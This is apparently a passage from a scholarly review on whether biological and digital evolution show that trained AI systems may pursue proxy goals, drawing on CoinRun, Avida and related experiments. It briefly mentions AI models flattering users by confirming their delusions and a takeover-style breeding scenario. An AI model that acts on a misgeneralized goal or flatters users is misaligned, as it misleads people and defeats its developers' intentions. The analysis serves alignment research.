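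Pope answered that Mowshowitz was assuming a cause common to the clowns and other car makers, when the example is built to have none. He granted that evolution and AI development share some causes, but said they can play different roles in the two cases. For instance, if agents trained by reward simply do what they are trained to do, that would be good news for AI, but we would still expect a large gap between ancestral and modern human behaviour, because different generations grow up with different experiences.

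He also put the disagreement in terms of probability. He was writing about the sharp left turn, but the same reasoning applies to the human departure from fitness. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a shared cause after the evidence = odds before × P(human outcome | shared cause) ÷ P(human outcome | no shared cause).

Both sides think the human outcome was nearly certain if there is a shared cause. Those who cite evolution think it would have been very unlikely otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is large and the evidence is strong. Pope thinks the outcome was nearly certain either way, so the ratio is about 1 and the outcome provides no evidence of a shared cause. He can also dismiss the alternative history because he considers it close to impossible with or without a shared cause.

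Pope's position is consistent, but he can claim "no evidence" only if he is almost sure of his explanation. Someone with a little doubt about the mechanism should treat the human case as weak evidence. For example, if the human outcome had a probability of 0.8 without a shared cause and 1 with one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25, and someone who had given a shared cause a 50% chance should raise that to about 56%. The human case is strong evidence only for someone who largely rejects Pope's explanation.

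Human evolution happened once, so nobody can measure how likely it was to produce organisms that pursue something other than fitness. With digital organisms, an experimenter could evolve many populations of learners whose knowledge is lost when they die, and many where it isn't, and count how often each kind ends up pursuing something other than fitness. This is a better reason to study digital organisms than their resemblance to humans. The experiment would test Pope's account of evolution, but we could not learn anything about neural networks from it alone.

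### Whether fitness is a target at all

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, disputes the comparison's usual premise that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness and got something else. Sotala thinks that evolution selects for particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 carry one copy of it and one of a variant for darkness, and 16 carry two copies of the dark variant. The breeder picks the moths that look light enough, which turn out to be all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, the fitness of each variant is the number of copies afterwards divided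 by the number before:

light variant: 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45

dark variant: 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5.

This breeder wanted light moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness. The two numbers measure how much that preference favoured one variant, and the arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) likewise argues that, under each of four definitions, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

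In nature the favoured trait also keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, and cleaner air later favoured light ones again. Some bacteria produce a toxin along with its antidote. Once they have killed their rivals, the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. Selection then removes the antidote too, and the toxin becomes useful again. But a developer who trains a network to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout. Sotala concludes that, if the analogy shows anything, an AI should be more likely than an evolved creature to keep doing what its makers selected it for. He also doubts that humans have strayed very far from what evolution selected them for. People limited how many children they had long before modern contraception, and most still want some. He advises caution about reasoning by analogy in either direction.

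A commenter on Sotala's post accepts most of these facts but denies that they distinguish evolution from reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go partly by playing against itself, may at first learn a tactic that beats weak opponents. When its opponents learn to defend against the tactic, training stops rewarding it, so the favoured behaviour changes in AlphaGo too, while the standard of success stays the same. Sotala replies that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria resemble a player who is rewarded first for winning and then for losing.

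The two cases are more alike than Sotala allows. One can describe the bacteria as always succeeding by reproducing, and the toxin as a tactic that works only against certain rivals. Sotala's description also fits reward in reinforcement learning. Reward determines how strongly the training algorithm reinforces what the agent has just done, and the agent need not represent or want it. In the two-rule model of selection and learning, average payoff played the same role in both processes. If fitness can't be a target because it is a measure of strength, then reward can't be one either.

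In the discussion, Sotala separates a weak version of the argument from a strong one. He accepts the weak version, that a behaviour that arose because it served some purpose will continue when it no longer serves that purpose. He rejects the strong version, that the human record shows an AI will by default depart so far from its training goal that nobody would recognize it. The comparison between mismatch and goal misgeneralization needs only the weak version.

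His objection does expose a problem with the simplest digital example, the Avida organism that keeps computing EQU after its bonus has gone. If reproduction is the constant standard, the organism now fails it. But following Sotala, one can also say that the experimenter was selecting for EQU and then changed the target, so the organism is still doing what its ancestors were selected to do. In CoinRun, the reward rule stayed the same and only the coin moved. A closer digital test would likewise keep the list of bonuses fixed and change only the situations the organisms meet. For example, the rule might reward EQU only when a certain signal is present, with the signal always present during evolution and absent afterwards.

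### Direct evidence from neural networks

A 2026 post on LessWrong goes further than Sotala and recommends giving up the evolutionary argument altogether. It argues that a broad analogy might reasonably have contributed to a guess about AI in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but that researchers can now train networks and observe how they behave in new conditions. The post compares this to estimating the casualties of a particular war, where anyone would use even poor information about that war before averaging over all the wars in history. It concedes that evolution shows that a process can select by some criterion and produce a creature with other goals, but denies that anything stronger follows.

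The post also argues that evolution produces a genome, from which brains then develop in many different environments, whereas training produces the finished network. Perhaps no genome can guarantee an adult who cares only about fitness, even though a brain that does so is possible. If so, evolution's failure to produce such adults is weak evidence about what training can do, because training acts on the "brain" directly.

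For predictions about today's networks, the preference for direct evidence is hard to dispute. The CoinRun experiment established more about goal misgeneralization than human prehistory can, because researchers could move the coin, hide it and retrain the agent. Applying such evidence to future systems requires extrapolation, however. Mowshowitz objects that people who expect experiments on current systems to reveal what will happen with far more capable ones assume what they need to prove. That is a fair warning about any extrapolation, including one from evolved programs, and someone who distrusts inferences from present networks to future ones should distrust inferences from Avida more.

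A reader of the post offers a different defence, saying that the real argument is the one from underdetermination and that it never depended on evolution, which is just one piece of evidence for it. If so, criticisms of the analogy do not refute that argument, and digital organisms could be further evidence for it.

### Training as selective breeding

Some people take a position between the two camps and keep part of the comparison. Another LessWrong post, written in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. Developers choose the text a model learns from and design the tasks on which they reward it, much as dog breeders decided what their dogs would experience and which ones would have puppies. On this view, judging dogs by how well they pursue genetic fitness in every possible environment is misleading, and it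 is more useful to ask whether they became what the breeders wanted.

By that standard dogs turned out fairly well. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The post also argues that developers have advantages over breeders. A breeder must wait for a useful mutation or combination of genes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to each example. Unlike a dog's genome, a language model can also represent complicated ideas, such as what its developers intend.

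The strength of this view is that it includes a chooser who can notice a proxy and do something about it, which natural selection lacks. A breeder who suspects that a dog is calm only at home can take it to a market and watch. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they put displaced coins into CoinRun's training levels. In the two-rule model, the chooser can raise the share of distinguishing situations above zero.

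A chooser can do this only after thinking of the right situation, though. Until then, a breeder will favour two dogs equally if they behave alike in every situation the breeder has checked. Choosers can also select for the wrong trait, like the breeders who selected the best layers in a coop and got aggressive hens. The post mentions AI models that confirm users' delusions because training rewarded them for being pleasant to talk to. It also describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with more devoted owners. Breeding therefore suggests that the outcome depends on how well the chooser can inspect and correct what is being selected, so it gives no general assurance of safety.

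The analogy fits some digital organisms better than others. In Avida, the experimenter writes the list of bonuses but does not pick the parents, because organisms reproduce when they succeed in copying themselves. When researchers evolve small neural networks, they often score each network on a task and copy the best. This is literally breeding, so such networks are probably the better comparison for this purpose.

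A more modest use treats evolution only as a source of hypotheses. One participant in the LessWrong debate distinguishes claiming that AI will be misaligned because humans are from using evolution to notice features of training that could produce unwanted goals. Once someone has noticed such a feature, the rest of the argument can be about AI. For example, an Avida organism would use energy to check whether a proxy is still rewarded, which suggests that the need for extra computation may favour the proxy in networks too. One could test this by penalizing an agent for extra computation and measuring whether it then needs more displaced coins before it learns to seek the coin. If it did not, the hypothesis would be wrong about networks, even if it held in Avida.

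This use is hard to object to, since a hypothesis can come from anywhere. But people have limited time, and an analogy can influence which hypotheses they spend it on. Pope reports that evolutionary analogies tend to look worrying at first and then fail when he examines the details, which has made him sceptical of all of them. Whether digital organisms are worth using in this way therefore depends on how often hypotheses drawn from them turn out to be true of neural networks.

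### Pennock on instances and Steel on extrapolation

Robert Pennock (2007), in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*, asks what separates a simulation of something from another instance of it, using Tierra and Avida as cases. Like McKinley and colleagues, he holds that digital evolution is real evolution, whereas a simulated storm is not a real storm. The *introduction to digital evolution* from the International Society for Artificial Life likewise argues that plant evolution differs from animal evolution in its material and constraints without being a simulation of it, and that Avida differs from both in the same way.

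If Pennock is right, a result from Avida is a result about evolution, and biologists can use it as they would use one from bacteria. They still have to ask whether it holds for other organisms, since bacteria and elephants evolve under very different constraints. But the claim doesn't connect digital organisms to networks trained by gradient descent, which have no population, offspring or inheritance. It does cover networks that researchers have evolved by selection, but those already count as digital organisms, so they cannot show that gradient descent behaves the same way. The claim may even make the comparison with deep learning harder to defend, because the more fully Avida counts as evolution, the more directly general objections to using evolution as a guide to AI apply to it.

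Applying findings about digital organisms to trained networks requires an argument about extrapolation. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott discusses the philosopher Daniel Steel's running example of aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds. Rats exposed to them readily develop liver cancer, while mice are far more resistant. Counting general similarities between humans and rodents does not help us decide which animal is the better guide to humans.

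*Models and mechanisms* sets two requirements for an answer. The answer must justify the inference even though model and target differ in ways that matter, and it must work with limited knowledge of the target. The second requirement prevents circular reasoning, because if we had to know everything about how aflatoxins affect humans before we could trust results from rats, we would no longer need the rats. Steel proposes comparative process tracing, in which the researcher sets out the steps from cause to effect in the model and compares them with those in the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. For aflatoxins, one such stage is how the liver detoxifies them, which researchers can study in human tissue without putting anyone at risk of cancer.

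The circle is a serious problem for using digital organisms as a model of AI. Aflatoxin researchers use animals because they cannot experiment on people, but AI researchers can train another CoinRun agent. When they can easily run the experiment on the network itself, a digital organism adds little. It could add more when training a network many times is too expensive, or when nobody can trace how the network acquired a proxy, provided that the relevant stages are alike in both systems.

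### Five questions that divide the three views

Steel's test also makes the general dispute easier to settle, because it focuses on particular stages. Both processes start with a system, expose it to a range of situations, change it according to its results and store the changes in some form. Conditions then shift, and the system fails. Those who see a common cause, those who reject the comparison and those who want a limited use of it expect different things at each stage.

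1. Do digital organisms fail in the right way? The common-cause view needs at least some of them to keep their skills and pursue a proxy. If they merely stop working, critics can say that the two failures were never the same, and even the limited use loses much of its appeal, since a broken program suggests few hypotheses about goals.

2. Do selection and gradient descent favour the same proxies? Supporters of a common cause expect a shared preference for whatever is simple or pays off often. Critics expect the details of each process to decide. On the limited view, a proxy found in an evolved program is a guess to check on a network.

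3. What does the size of a genome change? For critics this is central, because a genome too small to specify an adult's goals can only shape a learner, while a network's weights hold what it has learned. Supporters can accept the difference and still maintain that it affects which proxy wins, not whether one does.

4. Do varied environments prevent both failures? If lack of distinguishing situations is the common cause, adding them should help in both cases. Critics see no reason why the amount that works for one should work for the other. The breeding analogy puts most weight here, since a chooser can look for the missing situations and supply them.

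5. What does pretraining change? A language model has learned a great deal about what people want before anyone rewards it for a task, whereas the ancestor in Avida could only copy itself. Critics take this to break the comparison for modern AI. Supporters answer that a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, and those who favour a limited use may have to restrict it to networks trained from scratch.

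## Do digital organisms pursue a wrong goal after a change, or simply fail?

Whenever a change lowers a digital organism's fitness, the organism meets the first part of the definition of goal misgeneralization, low reward in new conditions. The second part, that a goal explains the organism's behaviour better than a fixed routine does, is harder to check. Langosco and colleagues tested a method for checking this in a small grid world, on cases where they already knew the answer.

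### The goal-or-routine test

Langosco and colleagues used no training in the 20-by-20 grid. They wrote rules that produce four kinds of path, to test whether their calculation would sort them correctly. In the familiar case, the path is the shortest one from a random start to the goal in its usual square. In the misgeneralizing case, the goal has moved but the path still leads straight to the old square. The incapable walker can follow only one route, from a fixed start to the usual goal. Anywhere else it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses that route, which it then follows to the end. The robust walker takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever the goal is.

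The calculation compares the probability of each path if the walker has a goal, p_agt, with its probability if the walker follows a routine, p_dev. In this grid, the possible goals are the accessible squares and the true goal, and the possible routines are fixed rules that choose the next move from the type of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). Both explanations allow for some random moves. If the two start out equally likely, then

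P(goal | path) = p_agt ÷ (p_agt + p_dev).

The results were as follows. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean that the path was more probable.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(goal given path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incapable | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing path was about 8 million times more probable under the goal explanation, while the incapable path was about 14 times more probable under the routine explanation. The misgeneralizing and robust walkers got the same result because the test checks only whether the walker has a goal. Telling them apart also requires looking at the reward.

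A simpler calculation shows why goals explain behaviour so well here. Suppose a routine must specify one of four moves separately for each situation, and all such routines are equally likely. A random routine has the right move in k different situations with probability (1/4)^k. A goal is specified only once, and a goal chosen at random from 400 squares is right with probability 1/400. If we ignore random moves and ties between equally short paths, the goal is the better explanation when 4^k is greater than 400, which is true for five or more situations. Behaviour therefore counts as goal-directed when it reaches one result from many different starting points. An organism that meets the same situation in every life provides almost no evidence of a goal, however difficult its task is.

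### An Avida organism under the test

If an experimenter replaces the bonus for the logic operation EQU with a penalty, an organism that keeps computing EQU meets the first part of the definition.

Its result on the second part depends on what we count as a routine. A routine could be a table that lists an answer for every pair of 32-bit inputs. A random table has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of being correct for any given pair, so after a few correct answers "produce EQU" would be by far the better explanation. But a routine could also be a short program in Avida's own instructions. The organism is such a program, and knowing the program lets us predict its useless steps and exact timing as well as its answers, while the goal explanation predicts only the answers. Under this second definition, which seems more natural since anyone can print out the genome, we would class the organism as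 a routine.

In Avida, it is as hard to say beforehand which routines are plausible as which goals are. An experimenter could avoid both difficulties by interfering with the organism. In the grid world, a walker with a goal reaches it from any starting point. The equivalent test in Avida would be to pause the organism halfway through a calculation and change one of the numbers it is holding. If the organism were pursuing a correct answer, it would start again or get there another way. More likely, it would carry on and output a wrong string, because its ancestors' numbers did not change mid-calculation, so checking for errors used energy without any benefit.

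The organism therefore fits neither category well. It still does a hard calculation correctly, so its capabilities have not failed, but there is little reason to say it has a goal. It performs a skilled routine that is no longer rewarded. The grid world contained no such case, because its incapable walker moved at random. The Avida organism that waits for a message is closer to plain failure.

### Changed reward and changed situations

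On Sotala's view of selection, an organism that keeps computing EQU has kept its target, and the experimenter has changed the standard for success by editing the list of bonuses. In CoinRun, the standard stayed the same and only the coin's position changed.

The two cases can be given the same form by treating the bonus list as part of the situation. Let e be 1 while EQU pays and 0 afterwards, and let R_e(s, a) be the reward for action a in situation s under that list. Now define a single reward function that takes e as an input:

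R*(s, e, a) = R_e(s, a).

R* never changes. The value of e was always 1 while the organism evolved and is 0 in the test, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end in training but not in the test. In their definition, Langosco and colleagues allow any aspect of the environment to change at test time, including e.

However, this argument also covers cases that are not misgeneralization, because any change of reward can be rewritten this way. Suppose an agent learned to fetch the coin wherever it lay, and the experimenters then began to penalize it for touching coins. If the situation includes e, this agent counts as misgeneralizing, although it does exactly what its designers trained it to do.

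The cases differ in whether the agent had the information it needed to succeed after the change. The CoinRun agent could see the coin, so the policy "go to the coin" would have succeeded both before and after. If a bonus disappears without any sign, the organism receives the same inputs as before, so no single policy can do well in both conditions, and low fitness doesn't show that the organism had acquired the wrong goal. A single policy can do well in both if the organism can sense the change or work it out from the consequences of its actions. For example, if a signal shows whether EQU is currently rewarded, the organism can compute EQU only when the signal is on. An organism that ignored the signal after a history in which it was always on would be in much the same position as the CoinRun agent.

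An organism's environment can also change without an experimenter changing it. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek point out that when organisms evolve together, the behaviour of some affects the fitness of others. The best reward function for an organism therefore keeps changing, and evolution has no fixed one to converge on. They propose rewarding simulated agents directly for the survival and reproduction of the genes they carry, including copies in relatives. This reward stays the same however other agents behave, though Abrantes and colleagues don't claim it is always the best one to learn from. In two simple worlds, agents trained this way survived and reproduced better than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm.

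Since a fixed reward of this kind is possible, crowding seems best understood as a change of situation. Survival and reproduction count throughout, and the neighbours are one more thing to respond to. An organism can often see a new kind of neighbour, so the comparison with CoinRun is fairer here than when a bonus disappears without any sign.

### Organisms that inherit something like a goal

An Avida genome specifies behaviour directly, so it has no separate part that could hold a goal. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), Batali and Grundy argue that an organism that learns during its life needs such a part. Some evaluation of how well the animal's actions are going has to guide its learning. If the animal learned that evaluation too, another evaluation must have guided that learning, and so on, so at least one evaluation must be inborn. Batali and Grundy call this inborn evaluation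 a motivation system. They stress that pleasure and pain are not features of the outside world. Animals had to evolve a tendency to feel pleasure in what helps them reproduce.

According to *Learning and evolution*, selection gives feedback on an individual's whole life as one number, the number of offspring. The individual's senses supply far more information throughout its life, but this information shows only very indirectly how well the individual is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of it into reinforcement signals that the individual generates for itself.

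The best candidates for evolved goals in a digital organism come from an experiment by Ackley and Littman, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). They wanted to know whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their organisms live in a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls, and trees to shelter in. Each organism inherits two small neural networks that both receive what it senses. The action network outputs a move, and the evaluation network outputs a single number for how good the situation is.

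The evaluation network stays fixed for life, while the action network learns from it. After each move, the organism compares the new evaluation with the previous one:

reinforcement = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier.

A positive result makes the organism more likely to repeat that move in similar circumstances, and a negative result makes it less likely. This rule doesn't refer to survival or offspring. An organism whose evaluation network gives high numbers near carnivores will learn to approach them and will probably be eaten. Selection can therefore act on the evaluation network only through what the organism learns from it.

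Ackley and Littman found that populations survived to the end of the simulation more often with both learning and evolution than with either alone. They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it lasted a very long time before dying out.

They explain its long survival by the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that ancestors had to learn gradually becomes inborn. Early organisms inherit an evaluation network that rates plants highly, but each has to learn to approach plants. A mutant that approaches plants from birth saves the time spent learning and leaves more offspring. After many generations nearly every organism is born with the habit, although none has passed on anything it learned.

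They attribute the extinction to "shielding." Once the inborn action network is good enough, it protects a bad evaluation network from selection. An organism that approaches plants from birth loses little if its evaluation network stops rating them highly, so mutations that damage the evaluation network can accumulate.

A small calculation shows when this happens. Let s be the share of behaviour that still depends on learning, and d the fraction of fitness that an organism with a damaged evaluation network would lose if all its behaviour depended on learning. The actual loss is then about s × d. If each birth carries a chance u of damaging a sound evaluation network, and repairs are too rare to matter, selection can preserve sound ones only if

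s × d > u.

With the illustrative values d = 0.2 and u = 0.01, selection protects the goals that guide learning only while learning controls more than 5% of behaviour. The Baldwin effect lowers this share, s, and can therefore undermine itself, because selection eventually stops protecting the goals that guided the learning.

Shielding produces wrong goals in a different way from CoinRun. The goals can go wrong without any change in the environment, and the organisms behave well as long as their inborn habits suit it. The danger comes when learning begins to matter again. In CoinRun, the critic's mistaken estimates stopped affecting behaviour once training was over, but an evaluation network keeps training its organism until death, so a faulty one can turn good habits into bad ones. If conditions changed and the old habits stopped working, a shielded population would have to rely on goals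 that selection had not maintained for many generations. Its organisms might then learn efficiently to do the wrong things, which would be closer to goal misgeneralization than anything in the EQU example.

Learning can also conceal inborn defects. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that learning during life at first worked against evolution in their simulated population. This stopped when they added an always-positive reward for mating. Learning then kept poorly adapted agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but it also shielded them from selection. Survival in such worlds is therefore a poor guide to whether inherited behaviour or goals are sound.

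### The 2026 reimplementation and the need for skill

Ackley and Littman's experiment is hard to repeat because they reported few of its settings and did no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt it in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preprint with public code. They tested both neural networks and decision lists, which here were two ordered if-then rules with adjustable numbers. They ran 4,000 trials for each strategy, with the same starting conditions for all strategies. Each trial ended when every organism had died or after 2,000 steps.

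| Strategy | Mean survival, neural network | Mean survival, decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 steps | 1,277 steps |
| Learning alone | 1,015 steps | 1,149 steps |
| Evolution alone | 837 steps | 1,013 steps |
| Fixed random weights | 905 steps | not tested |

Populations that walked at random lasted 864 steps (95% confidence interval 854 to 874). Neural networks that evolved without learning did slightly worse (827 to 846), and they also did worse than networks whose random weights never changed. The difference from random walking is unlikely to be due to chance, since the two intervals do not overlap.

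This matters because Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires robust skill. A population that dies out sooner than random walkers has not shown any skill it could keep after a change. If its world changed and it died out even sooner, there would be no reason to look for a wrong goal. The population that both evolved and learned did better, but it outlasted the random walkers by only about 24%. Even the best decision lists outlasted them by only 48%.

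The cap of 2,000 steps may explain much of this. Ackley and Littman report the interactions between learning and evolution over more than 3 million steps, and selection can do little in a small fraction of that time. The decision lists that evolved without learning outlasted random walkers by about 150 steps, so evolution alone can help in this world, but whether it does seems to depend on how the genome encodes behaviour. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo suggest testing decision lists over much longer periods to see whether the Baldwin effect and shielding appear there too.

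Selection could not have shaped the evaluation networks of organisms that learned without inheritance, so their goals were presumably more or less random. They still outlived the random walkers by about 150 steps. Perhaps steadily pursuing almost any goal takes an organism across more of the grid than wandering does, and so to more food. Whatever the reason, longer survival in this world does not show that an organism has acquired a useful goal. Survival of the whole population is also a crude measure of individual skill, because a population can last longer by reproducing more.

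### What Batali and Grundy's organisms add

Batali and Grundy give another reason for caution about Ackley and Littman's evolved goals. The evaluation network received the organism's own health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities largely determined which organisms died and which reproduced. An evaluation network could therefore do well by rating high energy as good, without discovering which features of the outside world lead to it. The rebuilt version also supplies both inputs.

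Batali and Grundy therefore built worlds without such hints. Each has 16 states and four actions. A "physics" function determines which state follows from each action, and a separate fitness function determines what each state is worth. In the easiest world, a state is a string of four binary digits, and each action flips one of them. A state with two 1s is worth +1, a state with three or four is worth −1, and the rest are worth 0. Every action flips a digit, so an organism cannot stay in a good state. At best, it can alternate between states with two 1s and states with one, averaging 0.5 per step. The input does not show which digits matter or whether they belong to the organism's body or its surroundings.

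In some of these worlds, but not others, organisms evolved motivation systems accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour. The outcome depended on details of the world and of the networks. The successful motivation systems also tended to contain systematic distortions, which often improved behaviour. They exploited regularities in the world, made its important features easier to learn, or encoded a useful strategy directly. Mutation and selection produced these distortions, which is consistent with the finding by Singh and colleagues that the best reward for a limited learner may differ from fitness.

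These distortions are good candidates for proxies. If a motivation system overrates some states because they usually lead to good ones, it should mislead the organism once they stop doing so. Batali and Grundy's worlds would make this easy to test, because an experimenter could alter the physics function and leave the fitness function alone, which would change the situations but not the reward. But a world with only 16 states leaves little room for skills that carry over to new places. Batali and Grundy also say that some of their models are goal-directed only in a very limited sense, since they predict only the immediate future.

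### A test with frozen organisms

To settle the question for a given kind of organism, an experiment would have to follow CoinRun closely. It would evolve the organisms, stop evolution, and then separate the proxy from the reward while keeping the fitness rule the same. The world that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt would need few changes. Eating a plant there currently restores up to 100 units of energy, and each move uses 0.3. Organisms can see up to four cells in each of the four directions.

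The experimenter could let plants grow only beside walls while the population evolves. "Go to the plant" and "go to the wall" would then usually lead to the same place. Before changing anything, the experimenter should check that in unfamiliar layouts the organisms find food and avoid carnivores much better than random walkers do. If they don't, the population needs more time or a different kind of network, and the test should stop there.

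Next, the experimenter would copy organisms out of the population and switch off mutation and selection. In the new layouts, plants would grow in the open, and eating one would be worth as much as before. Some trials would place a plant on one side of the organism and a wall on the other, at equal distances. The experimenter would record two scores:

- **Competence:** how well the organism avoids carnivores and collisions, and how directly it reaches whichever object it approaches.
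- **Goal:** how often it chooses the wall over the plant.

The scores have to come from the early part of each trial. A full store of energy lasts about 330 moves, and an organism that keeps visiting walls will eventually starve. If competence were measured by lifespan, starvation caused by a wrong goal would look like a loss of skill.

An organism that scores well on competence and keeps choosing walls would be a candidate for goal misgeneralization. It might only be repeating a fixed sequence of moves, so the experimenter could put obstacles in the direct path or start it from unfamiliar positions. An organism heading for the wall should go around an obstacle, while one repeating a sequence should get stuck. If competence collapses in the new layouts, the result is a capability failure.

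An Avida version would need organisms that move, because logic operations involve no navigation. The organisms could evolve on several trails marked with cues for turning and then be tested on trails that none of their ancestors had met. An organism whose genome stored a sequence of turns would leave a new trail at the first unfamiliar bend, whereas one that read the cues would stay on it. Only the cue-reading organisms would be worth testing for a wrong goal, because their skill would still work on the new trail.

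With 100 choices, an organism with no preference would choose the wall 50 times on average, with a standard error of 5. A count of 65 would therefore be strong evidence that the organism prefers the wall, but weak evidence about evolution in general, because members of a population are close relatives and may all have inherited the same chance trait. The experimenter would need many separately evolved populations and should count each as a single result. Some should evolve with plants in the open from the start, to show how often organisms approach walls for other reasons.

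Organisms that learn need testing both with learning switched off and with it on. With learning off, they resemble the CoinRun agent, whose weights no longer changed. With learning on, the outcome should depend on the evaluation network's inputs. If these include the organism's energy level, visits to bare walls will bring no improvement, and the organism may learn to stop making them. If the experimenter removes that input before evolution begins, the network may come to rate nearness to a wall as good in itself. Learning would then make the organism better at reaching walls while it starved.

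## Selection in a population compared with gradient descent

The test with frozen organisms would show whether evolution can produce skilled pursuit of a wrong goal, but not whether gradient descent, applied to the same network in the same world, would arrive at the same wrong goal. That depends on how much the outcome is affected by the update rule, which is the way a method turns scores into changes. Several mathematical results make selection and gradient descent look like almost the same update rule, but these results assume conditions that real populations often don't meet.

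### When mutation amounts to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied about the simplest kind of evolution that a network can undergo. There is one network, with weights x and a loss U(x), a number that measures its errors. Each step adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the loss does not rise, the mutated network replaces the original. If the loss rises by ΔU, the mutant replaces the original only with probability e^(−βΔU), so a large β means strict selection. As σ shrinks toward zero, the weights come to follow

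rate of change of x = −(βσ²/2) × gradient of U + random noise.

This process is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2 and some noise. The mutations have no preferred direction, but the network keeps more of those that lower the loss, so on average its weights move down the gradient.

Whitelam and colleagues compared mutation with gradient descent by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a deep network with 7,489 weights, they averaged the weights from many independent mutation runs and got essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. They conclude that networks trained by the two methods will generalize in the same way. If that held for digital organisms, the update rule would not affect which proxy emerges.

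There are several reasons to doubt that it does. The proof covers a single network, and according to the paper, more complicated schemes, such as communicating populations, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The match is also clearest for the average of many runs, whereas an actual organism comes from one run. In one of the simulations, individual runs bore little resemblance to the result of gradient descent. If half the runs learned to fetch the coin and half learned to run right, a network with the average of their weights might do neither. Finally, the sine wave task had no proxy to learn, and nothing changed after training. The claim about generalization is therefore deduced from matching weights, and nobody has tested it on goals.

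The proof assumes that mutations can be arbitrarily small, so it does not apply to Avida, where mutations swap, add or remove whole instructions. Small neural networks that evolve through slight changes to their weights come much closer to meeting this assumption.

Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a similar result for a lineage. The organisms reproduce asexually, and their genotype φ is a list of continuous numbers. Each birth adds a random mutation with variance µ². Grimmer follows a group of relatives whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve with variance σ², and shows that the group's mean changes each generation by

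change in φ = σ² × gradient of log fitness + random noise.

The variance acts as the learning rate here, because selection changes a group of relatives faster when they differ more. Mutation adds µ² to the variance every generation, and the approximation would fail if the group became too varied, so the method repeatedly narrows to a randomly chosen subgroup. This random choice, not genetic drift, produces the noise. Drift is random change that happens because a population is finite, and Grimmer treats the population as a smooth distribution, as though it had infinitely many members.

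A group whose members are all close together can't contain two distant clusters, one following the goal and one following the proxy. Grimmer can recover the whole population by tracking many lineages and weighting each by its fitness. But then the competition between rules takes place through these fitness weights, and the equation for a single lineage doesn't describe it.

### Why the two processes run at different speeds

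The most general link comes from Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. The Price equation, a standard tool in evolutionary biology, splits the change in a population's average trait into parts. Frank uses it to write the change made by selection, gradient descent and many other methods in one form:

change = metric × force + bias + noise.

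The force is the slope of performance with respect to the trait or weight. The metric determines how far a given force moves that trait or weight. Bias includes momentum, the tendency of some training algorithms to keep moving in the direction they have been going. Frank presents the formula as a way of accounting for change, not as a hypothesis, so it does not assume an infinite population or small mutations. It becomes a statement about gradients only when the variants cluster closely around their mean. The formula is too general to predict by itself which proxy a process will favour, but it can show where two processes differ.

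For selection, the metric is the variation present in the population. In the model with two rules, where a share p follows the goal and the rest follow the proxy, that variation is p(1 − p). In plain gradient descent the metric is a constant. If the adjustable number is the log-odds of following the goal, the force on it already contains a factor p(1 − p), and converting the change in log-odds back into a change in p brings in the same factor again. So p changes at a rate proportional to

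selection: p(1 − p)

plain gradient ascent: [p(1 − p)]².

At p = 1%, these are 0.0099 and 0.000098. The absolute speeds depend on the learning rate, so suppose that we set it to make both processes equally fast at p = 50%. With the payoffs used earlier, 10 for the goal rule and 9.8 for the proxy, the goal rule would reach half in about these times:

| Starting share or probability | Selection | Plain gradient ascent |
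|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 generations | 1,340 steps |
| 0.01% | 460 generations | 124,000 steps |

These figures are only illustrative, since real networks have many weights and no single parameter that chooses between rules. But the figures suggest that gradient descent could take much longer to abandon a proxy it has already settled on, because an agent that rarely follows the goal gets very little signal from doing so.

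The delay varies among gradient methods. Frank also discusses the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the adjustable numbers affect the agent's probabilities. In the model with two rules, this cancels one factor of p(1 − p) and removes the difference from selection. Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, rescales steps more crudely and would probably shorten the delay. The CoinRun agents responded strongly when only 2% of the training levels had displaced coins, so any delay in their training was not prohibitive.

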